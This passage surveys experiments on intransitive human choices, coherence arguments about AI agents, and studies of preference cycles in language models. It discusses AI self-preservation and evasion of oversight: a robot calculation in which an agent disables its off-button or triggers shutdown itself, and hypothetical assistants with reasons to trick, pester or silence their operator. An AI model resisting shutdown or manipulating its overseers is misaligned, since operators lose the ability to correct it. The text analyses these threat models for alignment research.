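The economists Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball criticised Nielsen and Rehbeck for implicitly arguing only one side to participants. A simple rule looks correct, and nothing on the screen suggested a reason to break it. Participants also read that their choices were inconsistent with the rule. Herweg and colleagues avoided that wording and only told people what the choice assistant would have chosen.

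The control rules address part of this criticism. If participants had wanted to obey whatever rule was on the screen, some of those who had accepted the rule requiring a cycle should have changed their choices to form one, but none did. However, the controls can't distinguish participants who believe in transitivity from those who only want to look sensible, because both will correct their choices to fit transitivity and drop the rule requiring cycles.

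Payment gives people a reason not to revise insincerely, since they may receive the gamble they switch to, but that reason is weak if they were nearly indifferent between the gambles. One participant told Nielsen and Rehbeck that the choices he switched were the ones that had troubled him most. He may have followed the rule to settle difficult choices, with little to lose by switching.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study of 500 people tested the independence axiom, under which mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which one a person prefers. Participants also took a test of whether they stop to check an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. Of those who scored below average, 36% changed their choices to fit the axiom and 17% dropped it, compared with 27% and 30% of those who scored above average. So the less reflective participants were more likely to bring their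 choices into line with the axiom, though the study didn't test transitivity.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball tried to avoid pressuring people by not mentioning a rule. In a survey about investing for retirement, they asked people to make equivalent decisions presented in different ways, then showed them their answers together and let them reconsider. According to Herweg and colleagues, participants on average revised their choices towards what the independence axiom implies. So people sometimes remove an inconsistency without being shown a rule.

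Their case is easier to resolve than a cycle because the presentations, like the two wordings of the disease problem, offered the same prospects. Once people saw that, they had little reason to choose differently in each. In a cycle, the three gambles are different, and the person has to give up one of three preferences but may have no idea which.

People don't always move towards the axiom, either. Herweg and colleagues report that participants in Humphrey and Kruse's work systematically violated the sure-thing principle only after reading arguments for both sides. An argument can lead people to drop a choice they were right to keep, or to defend one they made carelessly, so a changed answer isn't necessarily closer to what they wanted.

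### Slips, indifference and money prizes

None of these experiments first established that a participant had a stable cycle. Participants faced each set of gambles once, so many of the violations they later reviewed may have been random errors. In the main Bonn experiment, 28% of people violated transitivity in at least one of the two sets. Suppose instead that everyone had a ranking and made errors at the 16% rate that Baillon and colleagues measured in Rotterdam. Each set would produce a cycle with probability

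0.16 × 0.84 = 0.134,

and the chance of at least one cycle in two sets would be

1 − (1 − 0.134)² = 0.25.

Slips could therefore account for nearly all the violations, if people in Bonn made errors at a similar rate. With the gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, 45% of people violated transitivity at least once, compared with the 44% expected if they had flipped coins.

That doesn't prove that participants chose at random, since a mixture of stable rankings and stable cycles could give the same total. But if many of them didn't care which gamble they got, that would explain both the cycles and the reluctance to revise them, because someone who is indifferent has made no error to correct.

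Regret explains the pattern less well. When the format hid which prizes occurred together, 83.3% of the clear transitivity violations were intentional, compared with 73.2% when people could see which prizes they might miss. If people had kept their cycles because of regret, hiding this information should have made them less willing to keep them. They could still have imagined regret by treating the gambles as separate draws, but the experiment provides no evidence that this was their reason.

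A more basic limitation is how the experiments stated the rule. A blue circle stood for the same gamble whether the alternative was orange or green, so the rule in effect treated "blue, having refused orange" and "blue, having refused green" as one outcome. Someone who ranks those outcomes differently should turn the rule down, and Herweg and colleagues would then count his cycle as an intentional violation of transitivity. Broome could say that this person obeys transitivity and rejected only a description that left out something that matters to him.

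Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants accepted transitivity as a rule before they saw any gambles, when they had no particular reason to think about what they might forgo by following it. When they later saw that their own choices broke the rule, they could have objected that it ignored something. In two-thirds of these conflicts they changed their choices to fit the rule instead, which is fair evidence that finer differences between outcomes didn't matter much to them in those cases.

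The experimenter needs to know why some people keep their cycles. He could first repeat the choices to find people whose cycles are stable, as Birnbaum did, then show them their cycles and ask what, if anything, makes the same gamble different in two pairings. If someone mentions regret, hiding the result of the gamble he didn't choose should change his choices, but it should make no difference to someone who just doesn't mind being intransitive.

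## Coherence arguments about AI agents

Philosophers use the money pump to judge whether a person is rational, and some AI researchers use it to predict how machines will behave. According to their coherence argument, an agent whose choices fit no utility function does worse by its own standards, so capable agents will tend to make choices that fit one. Some of these researchers also conclude that such agents will resist correction and shutdown.

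### From wasted pennies to a utility function

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, set out the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He begins with a money pump like the stamp collector's, in which a diner pays a penny to swap his mushroom pizza for another and ends up with mushroom again. His strategy is dominated, meaning that another strategy (here, making no trades) would have left him strictly better off.

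Yudkowsky then argues that an agent must trade things off at consistent rates to avoid such waste. His example is Alice, who wants as much of each fruit as she can get.

| Trade | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

She ends up three apples short. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and the second only if it is worth at most two, so no single exchange rate justifies both trades.

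The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives he saves. Suppose he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. By choosing the machine instead, he would have saved two more lives and had $900,000 left over. If he leaves no such improvement unmade, he will act as though he had put one price on a life, even if he would be horrified to name it. (Large projects that he can't buy in part complicate this rule.)

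Yudkowsky uses a version of Allais's problem for choices involving chance. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. He imagines that a coin toss decides whether such a person gets to play, and that a switch, initially set to the certain $1 million, selects between the first two options. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble, because they prefer an overall 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If they win the toss, they now prefer the certain $1 million and pay another penny to move the switch back, so they have spent two cents and the switch is where it started.

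As with Gustafsson's sequences, foresight changes the result. Someone who knew that he would change his mind after the toss would keep his first penny. He would lose no money, but he would also miss the gamble he preferred at first.

Yudkowsky grants that a person may value the feeling of certainty in itself, but doubts that a minute's comfort should outweigh the prospect of millions of dollars. That may be good advice, but it is advice about what to care about, and Broome's rule for outcomes requires the same kind of judgment.

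He also says his examples are only reasons to think that a suitable theorem ought to exist, not proofs. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, even for a powerful machine. But he suggests that a machine much more intelligent than we are would look coherent to us, because we couldn't spot the mistakes it still made.

### From a utility function to resisting shutdown

An AI agent is corrigible if it readily lets its operators correct it or shut it down. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky calls corrigibility "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running until it achieves that goal. He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let its operators shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself.

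A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a robot's utility is 1 if the coffee arrives and s if the operator shuts the robot down first, and the operator will press the off-button with probability q. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected utility is

(1 − q) + q·s.

The agent gets 1 if it disables the shutdown button and s if it is shut down. It does better to disable the button when s is below 1, and to press the button itself when s is above 1. It has no reason to do either only when s is exactly 1, and then it is indifferent to shutdown.

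Stuart Armstrong's "indifference" method aims at this kind of balance. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes (2021) regards it as progress but not a full solution, since an indifferent AI apparently wouldn't repair its broken off-switch.

Yudkowsky compares training an AI to be corrigible to training a system on arithmetic until it has learned the general rules, then getting it to say that 222 + 222 = 555. Trainers might manage this for familiar problems, but he expects the exception to fail on new ones. The comparison assumes that accepting correction contradicts what the agent has learned, as 555 contradicts addition, but whether it does depends on what the agent cares about.

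### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that we can't predict anything about an agent's behavior just from knowing that it has a utility function. He pointed out that whatever an agent does, it maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to its actual history, meaning its full sequence of observations and actions, and 0 to every other history.

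A robot that either twitches or keeps still at each of three moments has eight possible histories. If it twitches, keeps still and twitches again, we can give that history a utility of 1 and the other seven 0, so that the robot's behaviour maximizes utility. We can do the same for any other history, just as we can remove any cycle in human choices by relabelling the options.

Katja Grace reconstructs the rest of Shah's reasoning in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). If every behaviour maximises some utility function, then learning that an AI maximises one doesn't narrow down what it will do. Since some behaviour, such as twitching on the floor, is harmless, the danger can't follow from coherence alone.

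Shah doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be harmless. He thinks people are likely to build AI that pursues goals, and he agrees that nobody would set out to build a superintelligent AI that only twitches. But he argues that these are claims about people and their methods, which need their own evidence.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked what it would mean to observe incoherence in the real world. He considered a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states, meaning snapshots of the world at one moment, the traveller has paid $150 to end up where he started, but if outcomes are histories, he may like round trips. Grace makes the same point by noting that an airline that flies you to Paris and back for a holiday hasn't money-pumped you.

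Ngo argued that neither way of defining outcomes works. If outcomes are whole histories, no behaviour is incoherent, and if they are states of the world at a single moment, many sensible goals can't be expressed. An author may want somebody to read her book every year for the next thousand years, but the state of the world at any one moment may not show whether that has happened. Similarly, someone who wants to play a whole song isn't satisfied by playing only the last note with a false memory of having played the rest.

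Even if an agent's preferences are only over states, an observer can interpret any record of its choices as coherent by supposing that it is indifferent to everything or has strange enough beliefs about what its actions will do. The traveller also never returns to quite the same state, because he is older and has new memories. We ignore such differences because they don't matter to us, but no theorem rules out their mattering to a machine.

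The loophole about indifference is easy to close, since an agent that prefers having more money isn't indifferent to paying $150. The point about returning to the same state is harder to answer because it is the individuation problem again. Ngo concluded that researchers should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment.

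### Counting only resources or end states

One reply to Shah is that he has chosen a useless kind of outcome. Real agents have limited money, time and energy, and an agent that wastes them will get less of whatever it wants. Yudkowsky's argument works within his examples because they all state what the agent wants. Alice wants fruit and the administrator wants to save lives, so we can check whether Alice could have had more fruit or the administrator could have saved more lives.

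Byrnes illustrates the importance of this assumption with a restaurant customer who makes the same pizza trades as Yudkowsky's diner but doesn't care about pizza. For a few pennies, he gets plenty of entertainment from making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. As with people who pay without complaint, the trades alone don't show that he wasted his money.

Limited resources still constrain this customer. If he could send the waiter running for one penny instead of three, he should, because he could then afford more trips. He can be efficient in this way and still care about what happens along the way, so a restriction to resources doesn't lead to a restriction to end states.

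Another repair is to count two histories as different outcomes only if some process that shapes AI systems, such as training or competition, treats them differently. Developers don't care which random pattern a robot twitches in, so those histories would count as a single outcome. Shah's construction would then no longer work for the twitching robot, and coherence would rule out some behavior. But developers do care whether an AI stopped when they told it to, so "stopped when asked" and "carried on when asked to stop" would still be different outcomes, and an AI could coherently prefer the first.

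### Asking for a simple utility function

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's construction but proposes a stricter test, under which a system is goal-directed if treating it as a utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. For example, a person can predict a chess program more efficiently by asking what move would help it win than by working through its code by hand. But a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is enough to predict the twitching robot. A program that modelled the whole world and then looked up which twitches had the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate.

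Efficiency here can mean saving time or shortening the description. The time saved depends on who is predicting. The description's length depends on the programming language, but switching between any two languages changes it by at most a fixed amount.

Shah replied that, as an argument for danger, this proves too much. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it is trying to do something, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. A defender can answer that danger also depends on how good the system is at achieving its goals, which is why a mouse can have goals without being a threat. But then goal-directedness alone doesn't establish the danger.

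The test is also of limited use for forecasting, because researchers need to know a good deal about how a planned AI will behave before they can tell whether it will be easiest to predict as a utility maximiser. Simplicity also doesn't favour goals that conflict with correction, since "do what the operator is currently asking" and "fetch the coffee" are both short descriptions.

### Pressure without proof

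Replying to Shah, Grace accepts that no behaviour is impossible for a coherent agent, but argues that coherence can still make some behaviour more likely. An observer may be able to invent a utility function for any sequence of actions, but the agent's real preferences may still conflict, and if they do, the agent has a reason to change.

Her example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes he can't attend. The program might want exactly that sequence of purchases. But if it instead wants the user to have a good membership and keep his money, and weighs those aims differently in each decision, it is wasting $1 a week by its own standards. A program able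 to notice this would have a reason to fix it.

Grace also compares two parked cars. In one, a couple are happy to sit and talk. In the other, a couple can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. We expect the second couple to settle their argument and drive off.

She describes three ways this pressure could operate: the agent might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or more coherent agents might outcompete it. She expects the result usually to be a less wasteful version of the original agent. If an agent will sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to value one particular sequence of trades. It will then pursue ordinary goals more effectively, because its preferences no longer work against each other.

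This is a better argument than a claim that the theorems compel AI to have goals, and Shah's construction doesn't refute it. But Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she is the main author, lists conditions that something like the following would have to meet before an agent corrected itself:

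- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic losses are large enough to make fixing it a priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It can alter its own preferences.

The third condition may not be met, because an agent with cyclic preferences might reason that since every trade in a cycle was an improvement, the loss at the end must be one too. An outside party such as the developer could correct the agent instead, but the correction would then be made to suit that party's own preferences.

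Grace's argument also does not determine which goals survive the pressure toward coherence. She says that an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is already coherent, so it has no internal reason to change. The same is true of an agent that puts a high value on obeying its operator. The pressure she describes should make that agent waste less when it obeys, but gives it no reason to stop obeying.

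### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) collects statements by AI researchers that an agent must either act like an expected utility maximiser or throw away resources, and denies that any theorem shows this. The best-known candidate, proved by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that a utility function represents any preferences that obey four axioms. It does not show that anyone who breaks an axiom will lose anything. That conclusion requires money-pump arguments, which make further assumptions about the agent and the offers it receives.

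One of the four axioms is completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose an assistant has no preference between writing a report and repairing a database, and still has none when the report is made slightly better. An indifferent agent would choose the better report, so the assistant's preferences are incomplete. No utility function can represent them, because it would have to assign the database repair the same number as both versions of the report, while assigning the better version a higher number than the original.

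A dealer might try to exploit the gap by having the assistant exchange the better report for the database, and then the database for the worse report. But the assistant can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It then accepts the database but refuses the worse report, so it loses nothing, even though no utility function fits its preferences.

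An observer who saw only those two choices could still fit a utility function to them by ranking the database at least as high as the better report. The agent may therefore look like a utility maximiser after the fact, but nobody could have used that function to predict its first choice. Thornley's objection doesn't justify cyclic preferences, since an incomplete ranking needn't contain a cycle. It shows that avoiding dominated strategies isn't the same as having a utility function.

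The philosopher Adam Bales has examined the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if it maximised expected utility. He concludes that this simple argument fails, but thinks that seeing where it fails helps us work out how to model such systems. The conditions listed by AI Impacts suggest one reason for caution about the premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. An agent that nobody is trying to exploit, or that loses only pennies, may have little reason to change.

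### An assistant that stops when asked

A hypothetical example involves all of these disputes. An AI assistant can be working, paused or shut down, and each change of state uses one credit of its computing budget. While the assistant is shut down, a small start-up program can still receive requests. The assistant is working at first. Its operator asks it to pause, then to shut down, then to resume work, and it complies each time.

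An observer who records only end states sees an agent pay to go from working to paused, from paused to shut down, and from shut down to working. Like the stamp collector, the agent ends up where it started, with three credits fewer.

Now let the outcomes include whether the assistant complied with the current request. Suppose complying is worth 10 to it, ignoring a request 0, and each credit 1.

| Request | Value of ignoring it | Value of complying |
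|---|---|---|
| Pause | Still working: 0 | Paused: 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Shut down | Still paused: 0 | Shut down: 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Resume work | Still shut down: 0 | Working: 10 − 1 = 9 |

The cycle disappears because the assistant has one preference, to do as its operator asks, and has expressed that preference three times. It has also spent its credits on something it values.

Unlike Shah's construction, this redescription makes predictions. The assistant should stay in its current state if the operator makes no request, and it should refuse if a stranger offers to move it from working to paused for a credit. If it went round the cycle without any requests, compliance would not be the explanation. The operator can still make it waste its whole budget by changing his mind often enough, but this is true of any agent that reliably obeys him.

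### What the claim about corrigibility assumes

Byrnes distinguishes preferences about future states from all other preferences. An agent with preferences about future states chooses between courses of action by comparing the states of the world after they end, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens during the course of action. The assistant's preference for complying and a person's wish to be a good friend are both examples of these other preferences.

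The claim that corrigibility is unnatural for coherent agents therefore assumes that the agent cares only, or almost only, about future states. If so, the argument about coffee is strong, because shutdown matters to the robot only through its effect on the coffee. But a coherent agent without such preferences may care more about obeying the request to stop than about anything it could achieve by continuing. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes writes that the argument for utility maximisation begs the question by assuming preferences about future states. He later added that he may have misread Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting them.

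But allowing preferences over more than end states doesn't solve MIRI's corrigibility problem. A commenter on Byrnes's 2021 essay pointed out that MIRI's paper on corrigibility had already defined utility over complete histories in its small example. The researchers still found no satisfactory formula.

The assistant shows why. Here are three ways it could value compliance, with each credit still worth 1.

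| Value of complying | Value of ignoring a request | Net effect of a request it obeys |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Gains 9 |
| 0 | −10 | Loses 1 |
| 1 | −10 | 0 |

All three versions obey every request in the example. But the first gains from each new request, so it has a reason to pester or trick the operator into making more. The second loses a credit with each request, so it has a reason to stop him from asking. The third has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to spend a credit repairing the line that carries his requests. These are the same three problems as with the coffee robot, although the outcomes now include compliance.

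In the discussion of Byrnes's 2021 essay, one critic argued that people want their requests to cause a corrigible AI's obedience, not just coincide with it, so that the AI would have stopped if they had wanted it to. The same critic cited a finding by the AI researcher Alex Turner that preferences over whole histories can lead to more power-seeking than preferences over states, so having preferences over histories doesn't by itself make an agent safe.

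Byrnes proposes an AI that scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then combines the scores and picks a plan that does well on both. The word "remain" matters because an AI that cared only whether humans ended up in control could take power from them now and hand it back later. Plans to silence the operator, or to rewrite the AI so that it no longer cared about human control, should also score badly.

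This is closer to what people mean by corrigibility than rewarding each act of compliance. But if the AI takes a weighted average and the score for paperclips has no limit, enough paperclips would outweigh any loss of human control. Byrnes also leaves open whether an AI could learn the idea of human control well enough for it to hold up in unfamiliar situations.

### Why anyone would expect an AI to care only about results

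If coherence doesn't show that an AI will care only about future states, something else has to. In 2025 Byrnes considered three possible reasons.

One is competition between AI systems. An agent that cares only about paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control, and may therefore displace it. Byrnes accepts that the first agent would make more paperclips, but he expects a single powerful AI to prevent rivals from appearing. He thinks it could do that while also having other preferences, just as the mathematician John von Neumann was extremely capable without caring only about results. This reply depends on his forecast of a single dominant AI. If there were many evenly matched systems, competitive pressure would be harder to dismiss.

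An AI's preferences about results might also override its other preferences as it reflected on them. Byrnes hasn't seen a convincing argument that this would happen. He thinks people who argue for it often treat a preference such as honesty as a rule that the agent resents and tries to evade, when the agent might apply all its intelligence to being honest.

Byrnes takes the argument from training more seriously. If developers reward an AI for results, training may select agents that pursue those results by any available means. Unlike the theorems, this gives a reason to expect preferences about future states in particular. It also explains why cyclic behaviour would be rare in such agents, since going round in circles wastes steps and usually lowers an agent's score. Byrnes finds the argument both realistic and frightening for AI trained mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a system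 learns from rewards. He hopes that a different kind of reward could produce something like human compassion and respect for norms, but says nobody yet knows how to write one.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more optimistic. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It argues that developers don't need to give AI long-term goals that would remain safe however hard the AI pursued them, especially when the AI is of intermediate ability and could help with safety research. On this view, developers can aim for more limited motivations. Such motivations would avoid the conflict with shutdown only if training produced them.

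Being able to write a utility function for an obedient assistant is no evidence that a trained AI would be obedient. We chose the assistant's behavior first and then wrote a function to fit it, which we could also do for a treacherous assistant or a twitching robot. Suppose developers train an AI on many requests but leave ten yes-or-no situations untested. The AI could behave in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different ways in those ten while behaving perfectly in all the others, and Shah's construction supplies a utility function for each.

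Developers who tested only whether the assistant obeyed would give all three versions full marks. To tell the versions apart, they would have to test whether each one would provoke a request, block one or repair a broken line if it had the chance.

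## Human and language-model choices as evidence about AI coherence

People are the most familiar example of capable agents that learn, and evolution, upbringing and competition have rewarded them for success over a very long time. A critic of the coherence argument can use them as a counterexample:

1. Pressures that reward success shaped people.
2. People's preferences remain incoherent.
3. So such pressures need not make a learned agent's preferences coherent.

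The conclusion is only that AI need not be coherent, so one real example of incoherence would establish it. That example wouldn't show that incoherence is likely in AI, and even the modest conclusion depends on whether cycles in human choice are real incoherence or coherence over richer outcomes.

### Three readings of the human evidence

If some of the cycles are real, they count against the coherence argument only if they caused losses, because the pressure towards coherence removes only cycles that do. Researchers have found few people who ever lost money through a cycle, and most people who did lose money to an experimenter soon stopped giving the answers that cost them money. So the human evidence may show only that cycles survive when people lose little or nothing by them. Under the conditions that AI Impacts lists for self-correction, an AI could keep such cycles too, but it could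 still be coherent whenever the stakes are high.

Evolution also selects for survival and reproduction, not for satisfying preferences, so an animal can survive best by cycling among feeding sites. Training may likewise reward something other than coherence over the outcomes an observer lists.

If the cycles are noise, the second premise is only that people make mistakes. Those mistakes lose little money when the options are close in value. Someone who picks the worse of two gambles 16% of the time, when it pays 10 cents less on average, loses an average of 1.6 cents per choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that maximising expected utility exactly is intractable, and that an agent with limited resources may do better not to try. So we should expect AI to make some mistakes too, as Yudkowsky accepts, but an agent that makes mistakes can still have a ranking of its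 options.

If people have coherent preferences over more finely described outcomes, the second premise is false and the counterexample fails. But this helps the defender of the coherence argument less than it seems to, because once outcomes can include regret, manners and reasons, Shah's objection applies, and predicting that AI will be coherent rules out very little behavior.

### The same rule for people and machines

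Both sides can go wrong by changing the rule for when two outcomes count as the same mid-argument. A critic might describe people's outcomes only by the money they win, conclude that people are incoherent, and then excuse an AI's circular behaviour by giving it preferences over whole histories. But if histories count, people's choices are coherent too, and the critic can no longer use them as a counterexample.

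A defender might make the opposite mistake by counting regret as part of the outcome to excuse cycles in human choices, then counting only the final state as the outcome for an AI and concluding that it will resist shutdown.

The assistant from the previous section, which pauses, shuts down and resumes work on request, makes the comparison concrete.

| What outcomes include | Person who chooses three gambles in a cycle | Assistant that obeys three requests |
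|---|---|---|
| Only the prize or the end state | Cycle | Cycle |
| Also the prize forgone or the request | Ranking | Ranking |

A consistent argument uses the same row for people and AI. In the top row, a coherent AI cares only about end states and has a reason to resist shutdown, but people may be evidence that pressure doesn't always produce that kind of coherence. In the bottom row, people are no longer a counterexample, but a coherent AI may be perfectly obedient. The defender's argument is inconsistent because it relies on the bottom row's conclusion about people and the top row's conclusion about AI.

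The same rule can count different features for people and AIs, since a person may care about regret and an AI may not, but each feature has to pass the same test. For example, we might count a feature only if changing it alone changes the choice in the predicted way. Hunger passed that test in starlings. An experimenter could apply it to the gambler by hiding the forgone prize, and to the assistant by withholding the request.

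### Fewer cycles in larger models

Researchers can also measure language models' choices directly instead of reasoning by analogy with people. In these studies, a model "prefers" one option to another if it picks that option more often.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers generally repeated each prompt ten times and presented each pair in both orders. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some, concentrating on pairs that looked close in value.

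They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² that allows for noise:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Φ, the standard normal distribution function, turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the formula fits, the model's choices follow one ranking, given by μ, with random variation.

They drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability that the preferences among them formed a cycle. That probability fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% for the largest. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' other choices more accurately than smaller models'. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the models passed the transitivity checks.

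The trend toward fewer cycles in larger models may reflect a drop in noise more than a drop in stable cycles. Small models could show many cycles just because they often fail to understand the question. Even a model with a single ranking would produce cycles 1% of the time if it erred on about 1% of its answers.

The figure also doesn't show that large models are more consistent than people, because Tversky's gambles, unlike Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, were designed to produce cycles.

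They treated each sentence as the same option whatever its rival, position or letter. Because that description is coarse, the low rate of cycles is a substantive finding. But the models' answers had no consequences, whereas the coherence argument is about agents that act and can lose something. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, even the largest models named their highest-ranked option only a little over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behaviour.

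The same caution applies to a result about corrigibility. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to show a stronger link between the strength of the original preference and how much they disliked the future in which it was reversed. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

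### When the order or wording changes the answer

Some models favour whichever option comes first, or the option labelled with a particular letter. The position of "You receive a kayak" gives no information about the kayak, so a model that changes its answer when the options are reordered can't be responding to new information.

Mazeika and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders of the options, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. They argue that answering this way does express indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, whichever option came first. Averaging also made the utilities fit better across many models.

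A small bias towards "A" would explain these answers equally well. Suppose the model values the car at $3,500 and adds $1,000 to the value of whichever option is labelled A. It would then give the same answers as GPT-4o, although it slightly prefers the car to $3,000. Averaging would count this preference as indifference.

If models choose by position because they can't declare a tie, allowing ties should reduce both position bias and cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) let models declare ties when comparing written answers, and both increased. The task was different, but the result counts against indifference as a general explanation.

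The size of the bias depends on the model and the task. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found little or no systematic order bias in GPT-4o, the model that favoured "A" in the earlier study. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a model ranked five responses at a time. A response's chance of being ranked first varied with its position from 17.9% to 22.4%, compared with 20% for an unbiased judge.

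The evidence on how wording affects models' answers looks contradictory. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors and changed the labels. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, each model's utilities remained highly correlated across these variations. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked five models 180 survey questions and found that reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted their answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

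Both results can be true, because a correlation across hundreds of outcomes, from a kayak to an asteroid strike, can stay high even if many choices between similarly valued outcomes change. The survey collected ratings, not choices between two options, so it shows instability but can't show cycles.

Unlike reversing a scale, some prompt changes give a model a reason to choose differently. *Randomness, Not Representation* also had models assess cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The paper assumes that these roles shouldn't affect the assessment, but they reasonably might, because an applicant and an employer can want different things from a letter. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* provides a clearer case. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was prompted to play a student and make the most budget-friendly choice, price alone predicted its choices perfectly.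 The model was responding to information about what the user wanted, so it is reasonable to describe the outcome more finely, as "the cheaper option, for a student on a budget".

### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, adapted a design that Regenwetter and others had used with people. They described violations of seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical safety, and asked five models which violation was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. They used six groups of descriptions, from most to least severe, and two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

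They read off the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2", so they didn't need to repeat any question. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word or symbol before it prints an answer.

| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, with every choice agreeing at least 50% of the time | 36 |
| One ranking, with every choice agreeing at least 90% of the time | 8 |
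| Some mixture of rankings | 13 |

The test is demanding, so passing 36 of 60 is a better result than it sounds. If the favoured option in each of the 21 pairs were random, the results would form a ranking with probability 7!/2²¹, or about 0.24%. A set fails if even one of its 35 triples is a cycle. The 24 failures could therefore come from as few as 24 cycles in 2,100 triples, or 1.1%, although the true rate may be much higher. These results needn't conflict with those of Mazeika and colleagues.

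The low score for mixtures is also weak evidence against a stable ranking, because uneven errors can make a model fail that test, as they can with people.

The effect of order is harder to reconcile with coherent preferences. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the model's ranking or the cycles it produced. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least serious in the other. Its choices formed a transitive ranking both times, so transitive choices don't show that a model has stable preferences.

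Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models now had a single ranking, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok it matched none of the 12 sets. Averaging had turned unstable choices into a ranking, whereas the university teacher's three rankings combined into a cycle. Averaging across groups also treats six different acts of disloyalty as one option. A model may have good reason to judge those acts differently, since some are worse than others, but it has no such reason to judge the same two acts differently when they swap places.

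All five models ran with reasoning switched off, so models that deliberate before answering may do better or worse.

### One noisy ranking or several rankings

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young argue that models' inconsistencies come from switching between rankings. They asked seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to compare jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each set had 50 items, and the models saw each pair in four wordings and both orders.

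Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity, which *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes as the most restrictive of three common versions. It requires that if a model usually picks A over B and B over C, it picks A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Nearly every model failed on every task, even with the wording and order held constant. They conclude that no single ranking with ordinary noise can explain the choices.

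That conclusion requires every item to be equally noisy, but the formula Mazeika and colleagues used allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. If A, B and C have averages of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5, the model picks A over B 84% of the time, B over C 63% and A over C 75%. It fails the test because 75% is less than 84%, yet it has one ranking and no cycle. So most of the reported violations need not be cycles, though some are. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

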